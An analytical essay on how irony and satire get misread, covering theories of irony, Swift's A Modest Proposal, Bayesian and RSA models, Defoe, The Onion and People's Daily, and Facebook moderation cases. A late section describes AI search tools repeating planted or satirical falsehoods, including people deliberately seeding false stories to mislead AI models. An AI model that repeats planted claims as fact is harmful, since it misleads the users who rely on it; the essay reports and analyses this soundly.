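Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed in 1981 that an ironic speaker echoes a thought she attributes to someone else, or to her earlier self, to show what she thinks of it. On their account, Nausicaa repeats Diana's opinion of the restaurant because it now seems ridiculous, and her question about the business card echoes her own hope that the lunch would be worth remembering. Both remarks make her low opinion of the food obvious, but her main purpose is to mock the expectation.

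The echo account also predicts, unlike Grice's, that people will see irony more readily when there is something earlier to echo. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) tested this with short stories in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*. In one, a speaker who has found her way announces, "We are definitely lost!" Readers were more likely to find the remark ironic if somebody had said earlier in the story that they were getting lost.

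The result favours the echo account but does not show that irony always needs an echo. Defenders of the account also allow echoes of opinions that nobody has voiced. Giora (1995), in *On Irony and Negation*, gives the example of "What a lovely party!", which on this view may echo a specific opinion or an imaginary one. This makes it hard to think of an ironic remark that would count against the account.

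Giora also notes that if the speaker is simply displaying a thought while ridiculing it, the sentence has only one meaning, and the hearer does not need to work out a literal meaning and then replace it. Booth's first step would then be unnecessary. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Booth was describing how a reader could justify an interpretation of a difficult text, and a reader need not follow his steps in order while reading.

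Clark and Gerrig (1984) answered Sperber and Wilson with a third account. In *On the pretense theory of irony*, they argued that the ironist pretends to be an injudicious person speaking to an uninitiated audience. Nausicaa plays somebody foolish enough to praise the food, speaking to imaginary listeners foolish enough to believe it. She expects Richard to see through the act, and both of them enjoy it partly because he does. Her scorn is for the remark, the person she imitates and anyone who would agree with that person.

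Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, reports that some theorists have found the echo and pretence accounts indistinguishable and others have combined them. The echo account seems to suit short remarks best. The pretence account suits a work like *A Modest Proposal*, which Swift writes entirely in the voice of one invented speaker, who has a wife and friends and is good with figures.

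For someone recording values, the bigger difference is between Grice's account and the other two. A program built on Grice's account would replace Nausicaa's remark with its opposite and record only that she dislikes the food. A program built on either of the others would record two views, Diana's that the restaurant is good and Nausicaa's that Diana's judgement is absurd. The second kind of record is much closer to what a reader needs for Huck Finn's chapter, where the town's view of slavery and Twain's view of the town both matter.

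On all three accounts, the hearer must know something the words do not contain. If Nausicaa said the same sentence to Diana out of politeness, it would be just as false, but it would be a white lie, because she would not want Diana to know what she thought. To tell irony from a white lie, a hearer has to judge what the speaker wants him to believe about her beliefs. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous cite a 2008 study of five-, seven- and nine-year-olds by Eva Filippova and Janet Astington. Children who could work out what one person believes about another's beliefs were much better at understanding irony, and this ability still predicted their understanding after the researchers allowed for age, memory and vocabulary.

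### What a literal extractor learns from *A Modest Proposal*

Swift's speaker begins by truthfully describing streets and roads full of begging women, each followed by three, four or six children in rags. He then calculates how many poor children are born each year. He estimates that Ireland has about a million and a half people, including 200,000 couples whose wives are "breeders". He subtracts 30,000 couples who can support their children and another 50,000 for miscarriages and early deaths, which leaves 120,000 births.

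Booth thought that Swift meant all readers of *A Modest Proposal* to see the irony, but only after the pamphlet had duped them for a while. The speaker first promises that poor children will help to feed and clothe many thousands of people, which on a first reading sounds like a plan for putting them to work. He doesn't mention until the ninth paragraph that a healthy one-year-old makes delicious food. He would keep 20,000 of the children for breeding, a quarter of them male, and sell the other 100,000. A child costs two shillings to nurse for the year and would sell for ten, so the mother would make a profit of eight.

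A literal extractor would record something like the following:

- Rich people should buy and eat the babies of the poor.
- Poor women are livestock, and one man is enough for four of them.
- Landlords have the best claim to the children.
- It would be good to have fewer Catholics.
- Nobody needs to worry about old and sick people who are dying of cold and hunger.
- Mothers who kill their illegitimate babies do something horrid.
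- Cruelty is the strongest objection to any scheme.

The last two entries are decent, and they contradict the first. The speaker says that the murder of illegitimate babies would move the most savage heart to pity, but later recommends buying children alive and "dressing them hot from the Knife". He raises the objection about cruelty when a friend suggests eating twelve- to fourteen-year-olds as a substitute for venison. Contradictions like these are Booth's third kind of clue. The speaker's style is a clue of the fourth kind, because he discusses infants in the language of cattle markets and recipe books.

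A program that detected the clues might classify the pamphlet as ironic and reverse everything in it. The table compares the results for five of the speaker's statements.

| What the speaker says | Literal record | Reversed record | What the pamphlet supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor children should be sold as food | Eat them | Do not eat them | Stop treating the poor as livestock |
| The crowds of begging mothers are a melancholy sight | Their poverty is sad | Their poverty is not sad | Their poverty is sad |
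| Cruelty is the strongest objection to any scheme | Cruelty is wrong | Cruelty is acceptable | Cruelty is wrong |
| The old and sick are dying of cold, famine and filth, and this does not trouble him | They are dying and it does not matter | They are not dying and it does matter | They are dying and it does matter |
| Nobody should talk to him of "other expedients" | The other remedies are worthless | The other remedies are worth discussing | Ireland should adopt them, though it probably won't |

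Reversing the literal claims in Swift's *A Modest Proposal* gives the right answer about eating children, but readers in 1729 already knew that was wrong. It gives plainly wrong answers about the begging mothers and about cruelty. For the old and sick, a program learning from the text would have to keep the facts and reverse only the narrator's attitude, even though both appear in the same sentence.

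The "other expedients" are the remedies Swift actually favoured. They come late in the pamphlet, in a long sentence where the speaker orders people not to mention them. They include taxing absentee landlords at five shillings in the pound, using only clothes and furniture made in Ireland, giving up foreign luxuries, and teaching landlords to have "at least one degree of mercy towards their tenants". The recipes and prices stop during this passage, and for once the speaker describes things that a government or household could decently do.

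Evidence from outside the pamphlet confirms this reading. Jack Lynch, who annotated an edition of *A Modest Proposal*, quotes Swift's 1729 letter to the poet Alexander Pope. In it, Swift complained in his own voice that two-thirds of Ireland's revenues were spent abroad, that the country could not trade with the rest, and that Irishwomen were too proud to wear Irish cloth even when it was better than foreign cloth. These complaints closely match the expedients about absentees and clothing. Swift had also urged the Irish to use Irish-made goods in a 1720 pamphlet.

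Reversing the literal meaning still gets this passage slightly wrong. The speaker says he will hear no more of such remedies until there is some hope of a "hearty and sincere attempt to put them into practice", and that he is worn out from years of offering useless ideas. This sounds like Swift speaking for himself, but a program that reversed it would conclude that he was optimistic.

Swift is also serious about the misery in the closing paragraphs, where the speaker attaches Swift's own account of hardship in Ireland to a monstrous question. The speaker invites his critics to ask the parents whether they would have been happier if someone had sold them for food at a year old. Since then, they have been oppressed by landlords, owed rent they have no money to pay, and had too little food, clothing or shelter.

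Nausicaa's remark about the food suggests how the three accounts of irony would apply. On Grice's account, Swift means that people should not eat children, which is true but not his point. On the echo account, he repeats the way landlords and economic schemers talk about the poor so that readers hear how it sounds. On the pretence account, he pretends to be one of those schemers, addressing gentlemen who would find the sums persuasive. The last two accounts both explain why the premises can be true, since a foolish adviser may know the facts and still draw a vile conclusion from them.

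Even with all this help, some statements remain doubtful. Stubbs (2020), in *Contemporary British Satire and the Problem of Jonathan Swift's Personae*, notes that Swift campaigned fiercely for the poorest people in Ireland but held rather severe views on "sturdy beggars", meaning poor people who could work but would not. Some of the speaker's contempt for professional beggars may therefore be Swift's own.

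The narrator of *A Modest Proposal* complains that Catholics are overrunning Ireland, and praises the "good Protestants" who emigrate because their conscience forbids them to pay tithes to the established church. Swift was a dean of that church and no friend of Protestants who dissented from it, so "good" is probably ironic. It is much less clear whether the complaint about Catholics is ironic, so a record of Swift's values should mark his view of Catholics as uncertain.

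### A small Bayesian model of one text

Booth's steps do not specify how strong a clue has to be before it should change a reader's mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a rough answer. Suppose that a statement is either sincere or ironic. Then:

P(sincere | clues) / P(ironic | clues) = [P(sincere) / P(ironic)] × [P(clues | sincere) / P(clues | ironic)]

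The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which express how likely the reader thought sincerity was before looking at the clues. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a sincere author would produce such clues with how often an ironic one would. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, and odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*).

Suppose two people read the same statement. One trusts the speaker and puts the chance that he is sincere at 0.7, while the other knows him as a joker and puts it at 0.1. All the figures in this example are made up for illustration.

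If the text is completely deadpan, a sincere author would be just as likely to write it that way as an ironic one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the readers' probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.1. Both have read the whole text and reasoned correctly, but the first will probably record the statement as the author's view, while the second will record it as something the author was mocking.

Suppose the text contains a clue, such as a recipe, that is 20 times more likely if the statement is ironic than if it is sincere. The likelihood ratio for sincerity is then 1/20. The first reader's odds that the statement is sincere fall from 7/3 to 7/60, which is a probability of about 0.10. The second reader's odds fall from 1/9 to 1/180, or a probability of about 0.006. Both now think the statement is ironic, but the first reader's probability of sincerity is about what the second reader's was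 before the clue.

A clue can also be evidence that a text is sincere. In his afterword to *The Kreutzer Sonata*, Tolstoy repeated Pozdnyshev's arguments under his own name, which he was far more likely to do if he meant them than if the story was ironic. If it was 20 times more likely, the trusting reader's probability that he was sincere rises from 0.7 to about 0.98, and the sceptic's rises from 0.1 to about 0.69. Without the afterword, the sceptic would have kept reading a sincere story as ironic.

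If the model is right, a reader's opinion of the speaker should matter most when the text has few clues. The gap between the two readers is 0.6 for the deadpan text and only about 0.1 after the recipe. Experiments that Mazzarella and Pouscoulous review fit this prediction fairly well. In a 1997 study, Albert Katz and Penny Pexman found that people judged the same statement more sarcastic when the speaker had a job associated with irony, such as comedian, than when the speaker had one associated with metaphor. Pexman and Kara Olineck found in 2002 that the speaker's job had a stronger effect when the context did not already favour a literal or an ironic reading.

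Swift's pamphlet also gave readers a basis for a prior. The London reprint has "by Dr. SWIFT" on its title page, and by then many people knew him as the author of *Gulliver's Travels*. Those who knew more about him had another clue at the end, where the speaker mentions a wife and a youngest child aged nine, since Swift had no acknowledged wife or children.

The model is too simple in at least two ways. It treats the likelihood ratio as a property of the text alone, but the ratio also depends on the reader. Someone who saw nothing shocking in selling poor children would find no clue in the proposal and would give it a ratio near 1. A reader's prior belief about the subject can therefore count twice, first in the prior odds and again in deciding what looks like a clue. This may be one reason audiences often find their own opinions in political comedy.

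The model also treats a text as either sincere or ironic. *A Modest Proposal* needs a separate calculation for almost every statement, and these calculations depend on each other, because a reader who becomes sure that the recipes are ironic ought to reconsider the praise of "good Protestants" as well. The model is still useful for asking what happens when a learner makes the same kind of error over many texts, since a deadpan text doesn't change a learner's prior belief about whether it is ironic.

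### Kao and Goodman's model of irony about the weather

The Bayesian model above takes the likelihood ratio as given. In *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather* (2015), Justine Kao and Noah Goodman, psychologists at Stanford University, built a model that derives the ratio from assumptions about why people speak as they do. They chose the weather as their topic because people often complain about it and a photograph can show it without words.

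The model belongs to a family called Rational Speech Act models, which treat understanding as a listener's reasoning about a speaker who is in turn reasoning about a listener. The weather, *s*, can be terrible, bad, neutral, good or amazing. The speaker also has feelings about it, *A*. She has some topic, *q*, that she wants to convey, which may be the weather itself or only some part of her feelings. The calculation has three stages:

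1. An imaginary literal listener hears the sentence *u* and takes it as true of the weather.
2. The speaker chooses a sentence that would give this literal listener accurate information about her topic, even if it misleads him about everything else. The probability that she chooses *u* is proportional to e^(λU). Here U is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener would assign to the truth about *q*, and λ sets how consistently she picks the best sentence.
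3. The real listener works backwards from the sentence. He does not know her topic, so he adds up the possibilities, each weighted by its probability:

L(*s*, *A* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) P(*A* | *s*) Σ_q P(*q*) S(*u* | *s*, *A*, *q*)

P(*s*) is what the listener already believes about the weather, and P(*A* | *s*) is how people usually feel about weather of that kind. S is the speaker's choice rule from the second stage.

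An earlier model by Kao and colleagues explained exaggeration, as when someone in California says "It's freezing outside!" on a cool day. The speaker is telling the listener that she dislikes the weather, and the sentence conveys this accurately even though it is wrong about the temperature. That model represented only whether the speaker had a negative feeling, so Kao and Goodman tried adding other aspects of emotion.

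In the first version of the model, the speaker's feelings could be either positive or negative, a dimension psychologists call valence. This version interpreted "The weather is terrible," said on a beautiful day, as literally true. A happy speaker would have no reason to choose the sentence, because a literal listener would learn nothing correct from it about either the weather or her mood.

The next version of the model includes arousal, meaning how worked up the speaker is. Terrible and amazing weather both arouse people, while middling weather does not. A speaker who is delighted by the sunshine and wants to convey only that she is excited can now do so by calling the weather "terrible". The listener, who can see the sun, concludes that the weather is probably amazing. Her words still affect his conclusion, because with the same view from the window the model interprets "The weather is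 ok" as meaning that the weather is neutral.

To test the model on people, the researchers needed to know what the participants believed before anyone spoke. They showed 49 people nine photographs, three each of sunny, cloudy, and rainy or snowy weather. For each photograph, participants imagined a person, such as Ann, looking at the view. They rated the weather as that person would and judged how likely the person was to feel each of seven emotions. A statistical analysis reduced the emotions to two main dimensions, which matched valence (about 69% of the variation in the ratings) and arousal (about 14%).

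In another experiment, with 59 people, Ann now stood at the window with a friend and described the weather with one of the five adjectives, which a computer picked at random. Participants rated how ironic she was being, how she would really rate the weather and what she felt. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave "The weather is terrible" an average irony rating of 0.90 for one sunny photograph and 0.15 for one photograph of bad weather.

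Kao and Goodman then compared several models by how closely their output correlated with people's answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The last row estimates the best correlation any model could achieve, given how noisy the answers were.

| Model | The weather | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes Ann literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Ignores what she says and goes by the photograph | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
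| Reasons about her valence only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Reasons about her valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The full model did best on every measure, and on valence it matched people about as well as the noise in the data allowed. Valence is the measure most relevant to learning values, because it concerns whether Ann likes or dislikes what she is talking about.

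In this setting, the literal model extracted values much less accurately than the one that ignored Ann altogether. The comparison exaggerates the danger of literal reading, since the adjectives were random and Ann must have contradicted the view from her window far more often than people do in ordinary life. Kao and Goodman also chose λ and the probabilities of the three topics to fit the same answers they used to judge their model, which would have raised its scores somewhat.

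The echo account does not easily explain why participants rated "terrible" as highly ironic when it described sunny weather. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous write that echo theorists count praise in negative words as irony only when it echoes an earlier fear or warning, and nobody in the experiment had forecast rain. Participants may have imagined a bad forecast, or they may have used "ironic" for any remark that was obviously untrue.

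Kao and Goodman acknowledge that their model leaves out both echo and pretence. It can represent what Ann feels about the weather, but not a third person whose opinion she might be mocking. It could perhaps detect Swift's anger behind his speaker's calm, but it could not identify the landlords as its target. The model also starts from photographs that show everyone much the same weather, whereas Swift's readers had to rely on what they already believed about Ireland.

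## Recorded cases of satire taken at its word

In 1702, Daniel Defoe anonymously published *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters*, a pamphlet written in the voice of a bigot, and he went to prison for it. Defoe was himself a Dissenter, one of the English Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England. Hostility to Dissenters had grown after Queen Anne came to the throne that year, and the pamphlet imitated Tory writers' attacks on them.

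Defoe wrote as if he were "a foaming High Anglican zealot", according to History Today's *Daniel Defoe Put in the Pillory*. His speaker wants to banish anyone caught at a Dissenting service and hang the preacher. He compares Dissenters to snakes and toads, which people kill as a kindness to their neighbours. This is savage, but nothing in it is as outlandish as Swift's recipes.

Some readers took Defoe's pamphlet as a genuine statement of the High Church case, while others suspected satire. Defoe later wrote that zealots had welcomed it and Dissenters had been frightened by it, which would mean that both his enemies and his friends took it literally. He had an interest in making the zealots look bloodthirsty, so he may have exaggerated how many of them approved.

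The government charged Defoe with seditious libel. He first planned to prove in his defence that leading High Churchmen had said in earnest everything he had said in jest. Others persuaded him to drop this defence, admit that he was the author and rely on the queen's mercy, but she did not grant it. The court fined him 200 marks and sentenced him to stand three times in the pillory and to stay in prison for as long as the queen pleased. He stood in the pillory on the last three days of July 1703 and went bankrupt while in prison.

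The evidence of misreading comes from the pamphlet's first readers, who did not know the author's name. The sentence the judges gave him does not prove that they misread it too. By then they knew he had written it, and it had embarrassed the Tory ministry, which was reason enough to punish him whether or not he was joking.

Defoe's abandoned defence also explains why those readers had such difficulty. If sincere writers had already said the same things, the words were hardly evidence of irony, and readers had to rely on their prior beliefs about who writes such pamphlets. Defoe had hidden the most useful clue, which was that he was a Dissenter himself.

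### Poe's law

Internet users call this difficulty Poe's law, after a 2005 argument about creationism on christianforums.com. One user told another that it was a good thing he had included a winking face, because otherwise people might think he was serious. Nathan Poe replied that *someone* would mistake any parody of a creationist for the real thing unless it had a winking smiley or some other blatant sign of humour. Others later extended the law to extreme views in general.

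The advice to mark jokes online was already common in 2005. Poe added a reason for it. Some sincere opinions are so extreme that a parodist can't exaggerate them enough to be sure readers will recognize the parody. The same overlap should also lead readers to mistake some sincere extremists for parodists.

Poe's law is a rule of thumb, not a research finding. A single confused reader is enough to confirm it, so it holds whether a parody fools one reader in a million or half its audience.

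Individual cases show that people and machines do take satire literally, and a good record often shows how the mistake happened. But the cases don't give an error rate, because nobody counts the readers who understood the joke, and journalists tend to pick the most embarrassing failures. Estimating how often people believe satirical news requires surveys and experiments.

### The *People's Daily* and Kim Jong Un

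In November 2012 The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, named the North Korean dictator Kim Jong Un its Sexiest Man Alive. The website of the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of China's Communist Party, reported the award as news on 27 November. The site copied The Onion's description of Kim as a "Pyongyang-bred heartthrob" with a "devastatingly handsome, round face" (Associated Press, 2012).

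According to the Bangkok Post, the People's Daily site copied two paragraphs word for word and ran the report in English and Chinese. It credited "US website The Onion" without mentioning that The Onion is satirical. The Los Angeles Times' *Kim Jong Un ‘sexiest man,’ Onion says; China’s People’s Daily buys it* reported that the site added 55 photographs, beginning with one of Kim on horseback.

Foreign newspapers picked up the story, and it spread widely on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The *People's Daily* took the report down. One of its editors told Britain's *Telegraph* that he hoped the incident would not attract too much attention, according to Global Voices' *Chinese Netizens React* (2012).

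This case comes closer to value inversion than most newspaper blunders. The Onion praised Kim's looks and "impeccable fashion sense" to mock him, and the *People's Daily* reprinted the sentences almost unchanged as a compliment.

The site's staff named The Onion as their source, which was the strongest clue and would have been enough for anyone who knew what The Onion was. Ignorance, one of the handicaps Booth lists, is probably the main explanation here. Prior belief may also have contributed. The Los Angeles Times noted that China's ruling party had close ties with North Korea's, and editors used to respectful coverage of an ally's leader might not find flattery suspicious. Nobody seems to have established what the person who posted the report believed, so they may have copied it carelessly or posted it as a very daring joke.

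### Whether *The Prince* is satire

Readers have never fully agreed on whether Niccolò Machiavelli was serious in *The Prince*, whereas everyone now agrees that Defoe and The Onion were joking. In this short handbook for rulers, written in 1513, Machiavelli advises a prince to learn how not to be good, to break his word when keeping it would hurt him, and to prefer being feared to being loved if he cannot be both. He holds up Cesare Borgia, a pope's son who conquered much of central Italy, as a model for new rulers. Borgia once put a brutal deputy in charge of a province. When the people came to hate the deputy, Borgia had him cut in two and the body left in a public square.

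If Machiavelli was mocking princes, most of the book's readers over five centuries have taken him to believe the opposite of what he thought.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought readers had misread Machiavelli's *The Prince*. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he called it the book of republicans and wrote that Machiavelli pretended to give lessons to kings but gave great ones to the people. In a note that appeared in a later edition, he explained that Machiavelli loved liberty but had to disguise it under the Medici, the family that then ruled Florence. As evidence, he cited Machiavelli's choice of a detestable hero, Cesare Borgia, and the contradiction between the maxims of *The Prince* and those of the *Discourses on Livy*, a much longer book that favours republics. Rousseau was describing a hidden purpose more than a satire, but he did think Machiavelli voiced views he didn't endorse.

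In *Machiavelli's Prince: Political Science or Political Satire?* (1958), the American historian Garrett Mattingly argued that *The Prince* was satire, based largely on Machiavelli's life. Machiavelli served the Florentine republic for fourteen years until the Medici overthrew it in 1512. The new government dismissed him, then imprisoned and tortured him on suspicion of plotting. Mattingly thought it would be strange for such a man to write a sincere manual for tyrants a few months later. Machiavelli had also met Borgia as an envoy and watched him lose everything in 1503, and his dispatches from that time are scornful. Mattingly therefore read the praise of Borgia as mockery that Florentines would have recognised. He admitted that most scholars disagreed with him.

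The best evidence that Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* sincerely is a letter he sent to his friend Francesco Vettori on 10 December 1513. In it he asks whether he should present the book to a member of the Medici family. He says he wants the Medici to employ him, even if they start him off rolling stones, and that anyone who read the book would see he had not slept or played away his fifteen years of studying statecraft. An unemployed official who wanted work would have had much more reason to write the book in earnest than to send a lampoon of princes to the princes who had recently had him tortured.

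The historian Hans Baron answered the argument from the *Discourses* in *Machiavelli: The Republican Citizen and the Author of 'The Prince'* (1961). On his dating, Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* first and returned to republican ideas afterwards, so the two books can differ without either being satire. They also differ less than Rousseau suggested. In the *Discourses*, Machiavelli excuses Romulus for killing his brother, on the grounds that it served the founding of Rome. Anyone who calls *The Prince* satire because its advice is ruthless has to explain why similar advice appears in the *Discourses*, which supposedly contain Machiavelli's real opinions.

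Mary Dietz proposed a third possibility in *Trapping the Prince* (1986), that Machiavelli gave the Medici bad advice on purpose. He told the new prince to live in the city he had taken and to arm its citizens, which in Florence would have made it easier for republicans to overthrow him. On this theory the book is a deception rather than irony, since Machiavelli would not have wanted its main reader to see through it. Her theory explains the request for a job, but not why he would have kept up the pretence in a private letter to a friend.

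The evidence favours a sincere reading of *The Prince*. The letter fits an earnest book much better than a satirical one. Rousseau and Mattingly had a real puzzle to explain, but people who have suffered under a government do sometimes ask it for work. Isaiah Berlin observed in *The Originality of Machiavelli* that some interpreters called the book a satire because they thought Machiavelli could not literally have meant what he said. Readers of *The Kreutzer Sonata* face the same temptation. If Berlin was right, Machiavelli's admirers thought too well of him, so they imagined irony and credited the book with the values they wished it had.

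### Jokes in Google's AI answers

In May 2024 Google extended AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes above the ordinary search results, to everyone in the United States. Users soon found that the feature recommended eating rocks. Many of the screenshots then in circulation were fakes, but *Google's AI search setback*, from Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, independently confirmed that AI Overviews suggested eating one to three rocks a day, an idea that came from The Onion. The Journal (2024), an Irish news site, traced the answer to the website of the company ResFrac, which had copied the text of the Onion article.

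About a week later, Google explained what had happened in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and hardly any web pages discussed the question seriously. Google called this a "data void". The copy on a geological software provider's site was one of the few pages that addressed the question, so the feature summarised that page and linked to it.

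The system extracted the claim literally from a copy of The Onion's article on a geology company's website. Google said that it designed AI Overviews to show only information backed up by top search results. This summary matched its source, so checking the answer against the page would have found no error.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes in response. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and humour, and restricted the use of user-written material in answers that could mislead people. That restriction dealt with sarcastic forum posts, which Google blamed for advice to stick cheese to pizza with glue. Google also reported that AI Overviews had broken its content policies on fewer than one in seven million distinct queries. That figure covers harmful, obscene or similar material, so it does not measure how often the feature misread a joke.

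Ben Black, who runs Cwmbran Life, a news site for a Welsh town, used to publish a false story every April Fools' Day. In 2020 he wrote that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He made up the number and added a quotation from an imaginary resident. That afternoon he marked the story as a prank, but a larger national news site copied it the next day and never took it down.

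On 1 April 2025 Black searched for his old stories and found Google's AI presenting the roundabout record as real, according to the BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'*. A website for learner drivers had also repeated it. Google told the BBC it was looking into the matter. Black said the experience had put him off writing such stories.

In both cases, the copy lacked the information that marked the original as a joke. The copy of The Onion's article omitted the newspaper's name, and Black's correction never reached the site that had copied his story. Even a writer who labels satire carefully can't control whether the label stays with the text when other people republish it.

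AI search tools were still repeating invented stories in 2026. In February, the security expert Bruce Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quoted the BBC reporter Thomas Germain's account of publishing a spoof article on his own website about the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists. By Germain's account, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews repeated the article's claims, as did ChatGPT, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The chatbots sometimes remarked that the article might be a joke. Germain then added the words "this is not satire", and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. Booth had warned that even an author's direct statement may be ironic, and Germain's was false but apparently effective. One reporter's informal test can't establish how much the added words mattered, though.

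In June, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI told users that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes this partly to the system muddling its sources and partly to members of a Reddit forum who write false stories to mislead AI models. In August, Google's AI Overview falsely announced the death of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. *A Google AI eltemette Sam Altmant, az OpenAI még élő vezérét*, a Hungarian report from PCWPlus, attributes the error to a prank.

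AI search products were still repeating claims that people had made up, so in that broad sense the fault persisted at least until August 2026. Unlike most satirists, however, the Reddit users wanted machines to treat their claims as true. A system that repeats a planted lie may still recognise an Onion article as satire, so the 2026 cases are weak evidence about how systems handle satire. Measuring how well they recognise it requires testing them on a set of texts known to be satirical.

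These AI cases are also mostly about facts. Overstating the number of roundabouts in Cwmbran has no bearing on values, and the advice about rocks wrongly treats them as food without implying any unusual view of what people should care about. The cases do confirm that a system can take a joke literally and repeat it confidently, which is the first step in value inversion, but they don't show that an AI product has come to favour cruelty after being trained on satire such as Swift's.

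### Facebook and the "two buttons" meme

Content moderators have to judge a user's attitude as well as the facts, because a platform's rules may forbid an insult but allow users to quote it to condemn it. On 24 December 2020, an American Facebook user posted a version of a popular cartoon in which a sweating man cannot decide which of two red buttons to press. The user covered the man's face with a Turkish flag. One button was labelled "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it."

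A user in Sri Lanka reported the comment, and two moderators reviewed it. One thought it broke Facebook's rule on hate speech, and the other its rule on cruel and insensitive content. Facebook removed it under the second rule. When the commenter appealed, the company upheld the removal but changed the reason to hate speech without telling them.

The case went to the Oversight Board, an independent body that can overrule the company's decisions on individual posts. Its *“Two buttons” meme* decision sets out the arguments in unusual detail. Facebook found that the first button broke none of its rules, but it objected to the second for calling Armenians criminals because of their ethnicity. The company allowed people to share hateful statements to condemn them, but only if they made that intention clear. It argued that the sweating man could be either condemning the two statements or embracing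 them.

*Oversight Board tells Facebook to reinstate Armenian Genocide content* (2021) reports that on 20 May 2021 the Board ordered Facebook to restore the comment. A majority held that moderators should judge the cartoon as a whole. People normally use the two-buttons format to expose a contradiction, not to recommend either choice. The two statements here contradict each other because one denies that the massacre happened and the other says the victims deserved it. The flag showed that the cartoon was attributing this contradiction to the Turkish government. The majority also relied on that government's known position on the genocide, and on the "thinking face" emoji that the user had placed before the cartoon, which people often use sarcastically.

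On this reading, Facebook had inverted the comment's values. In the name of protecting Armenians, it removed a comment that criticised the Turkish government in support of them. The moderators and the company's own reviewers had assumed that the commenter endorsed the view the comment voiced, or at least had not been willing to rule that out.

A minority of the Board thought the user's intention was unclear. They agreed that satire deserves protection and may be ambiguous, but said it should not leave readers unsure whether it is attacking the Turkish government or the Armenian people. They wanted the user to state the intention openly. The majority replied that satire loses some of its effect if its authors have to explain it.

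The user stated that the comment was meant to point out "the irony of a particular historical event", which fits the majority's reading but does not settle the matter, because it does not name a target. The majority's reading still seems much better, because a sincere denier would have little reason to put a Turkish flag on a man sweating over his own inconsistency. But someone who knew nothing about Turkey's position would miss most of this, and the moderators may have had little time to find out.

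The Board made three recommendations that bear directly on satire:

- Facebook should publish its exception for satire. The company had dropped a broader exception for humour after a civil rights audit in 2020, saying that it could not define what is funny in a way that worked at its scale. It had kept a narrower one for satire but left it out of its public rules.
- Moderators should have enough time to assess satire and should be able to consult the company's local teams about its background. The company should encourage them to pass a case on when they are not sure whether a meme is satirical.
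- Users should be able to say in an appeal that their post is satire or that it condemns the hatred it repeats, and people should review such appeals first.

Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, restored the comment. Meta (2023) says on its page about the case that it does not allow hate speech "even in the context of satire", which is hard to reconcile with the exception it had described to the auditors. It nevertheless agreed to add information about that exception to its public rules, as Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its ‘Satire Exception’ for Moderating Content* reported. Meta also committed to letting users claim an exception when they appeal (*Adding Context to User Appeals*). Reviewers then have the author's statement of intent, which readers of Defoe's anonymous pamphlet lacked, although a user who meant the insult could make the same claim.

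## Studies of audiences for comic portraits of bigots

Researchers can measure how often people misread satire by showing a group the same piece and asking each person what it means. The best-known early studies used two comic bigots: Mr. Biggott, a cartoon character of the 1940s, and Archie Bunker, the father in the American television comedy *All in the Family*.

A comic bigot states prejudiced views so that the audience will laugh at him. A study of his audience can measure at least three things:

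- *Recognition* is whether viewers realise that the work is satire.
- *Targeting* is whether they can tell whom or what it ridicules.
- *Agreement* is whether they share the view the bigot voices.

In one cartoon, Mr. Biggott glowers at a billboard honouring the local war heroes and says, "Berkowitz, Fabrizio, Ginsberg, Kelly – disgraceful!" A reader who takes this for a plain attack on immigrants misses the satire, and one who thinks the joke is about foreign surnames mistakes its target. Both would record the opposite of what the cartoonist meant. But a bigot who sees that the cartoonist is laughing at Mr. Biggott, and still thinks Mr. Biggott is right, would record the cartoon's values correctly and then reject them. Value inversion is therefore a failure to recognise the satire or its target, and a reader's agreement with the bigot does not prove that it has happened.

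### The Mr. Biggott cartoons

The American Jewish Committee commissioned nine cartoons about Mr. Biggott from Carl Rose, who drew for *The New Yorker*. It distributed them to more than 80 newspapers in 1945, according to *The Bureau of Applied Social Research and Comics Studies in the 1940s* (Giner-Monfort, 2024). Rose drew Mr. Biggott as a cantankerous, well-dressed man with a tiny head, and hung a cobweb from it to suggest that his ideas were out of date.

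The Committee asked the Bureau of Applied Social Research at Columbia University to find out how readers interpreted Mr. Biggott. Interviewers showed three of the cartoons to 160 white, non-Jewish, working-class men in New York and questioned each man for one to three hours. One was the cartoon with the war heroes. In another, Mr. Biggott lies ill in bed and tells a startled doctor that he will accept only "sixth-generation American blood". In the last, he tells an American Indian that his company employs only "100 per cent Americans".

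Patricia Kendall and Katherine Wolf described the results in a chapter of Lazarsfeld and Stanton's *Communications Research, 1948-1949* (1949). They counted a man as understanding the cartoons if he saw both that they were about prejudice and that they made fun of it. After seeing all three, 36% of the men understood them. Another 31% saw neither point, and many of them took the drawings for ordinary newspaper comics. In what Kendall and Wolf called a "boomerang", the remaining 33% saw the prejudice but missed the ridicule, and concluded that somebody had published the cartoons to stir up racial hatred.

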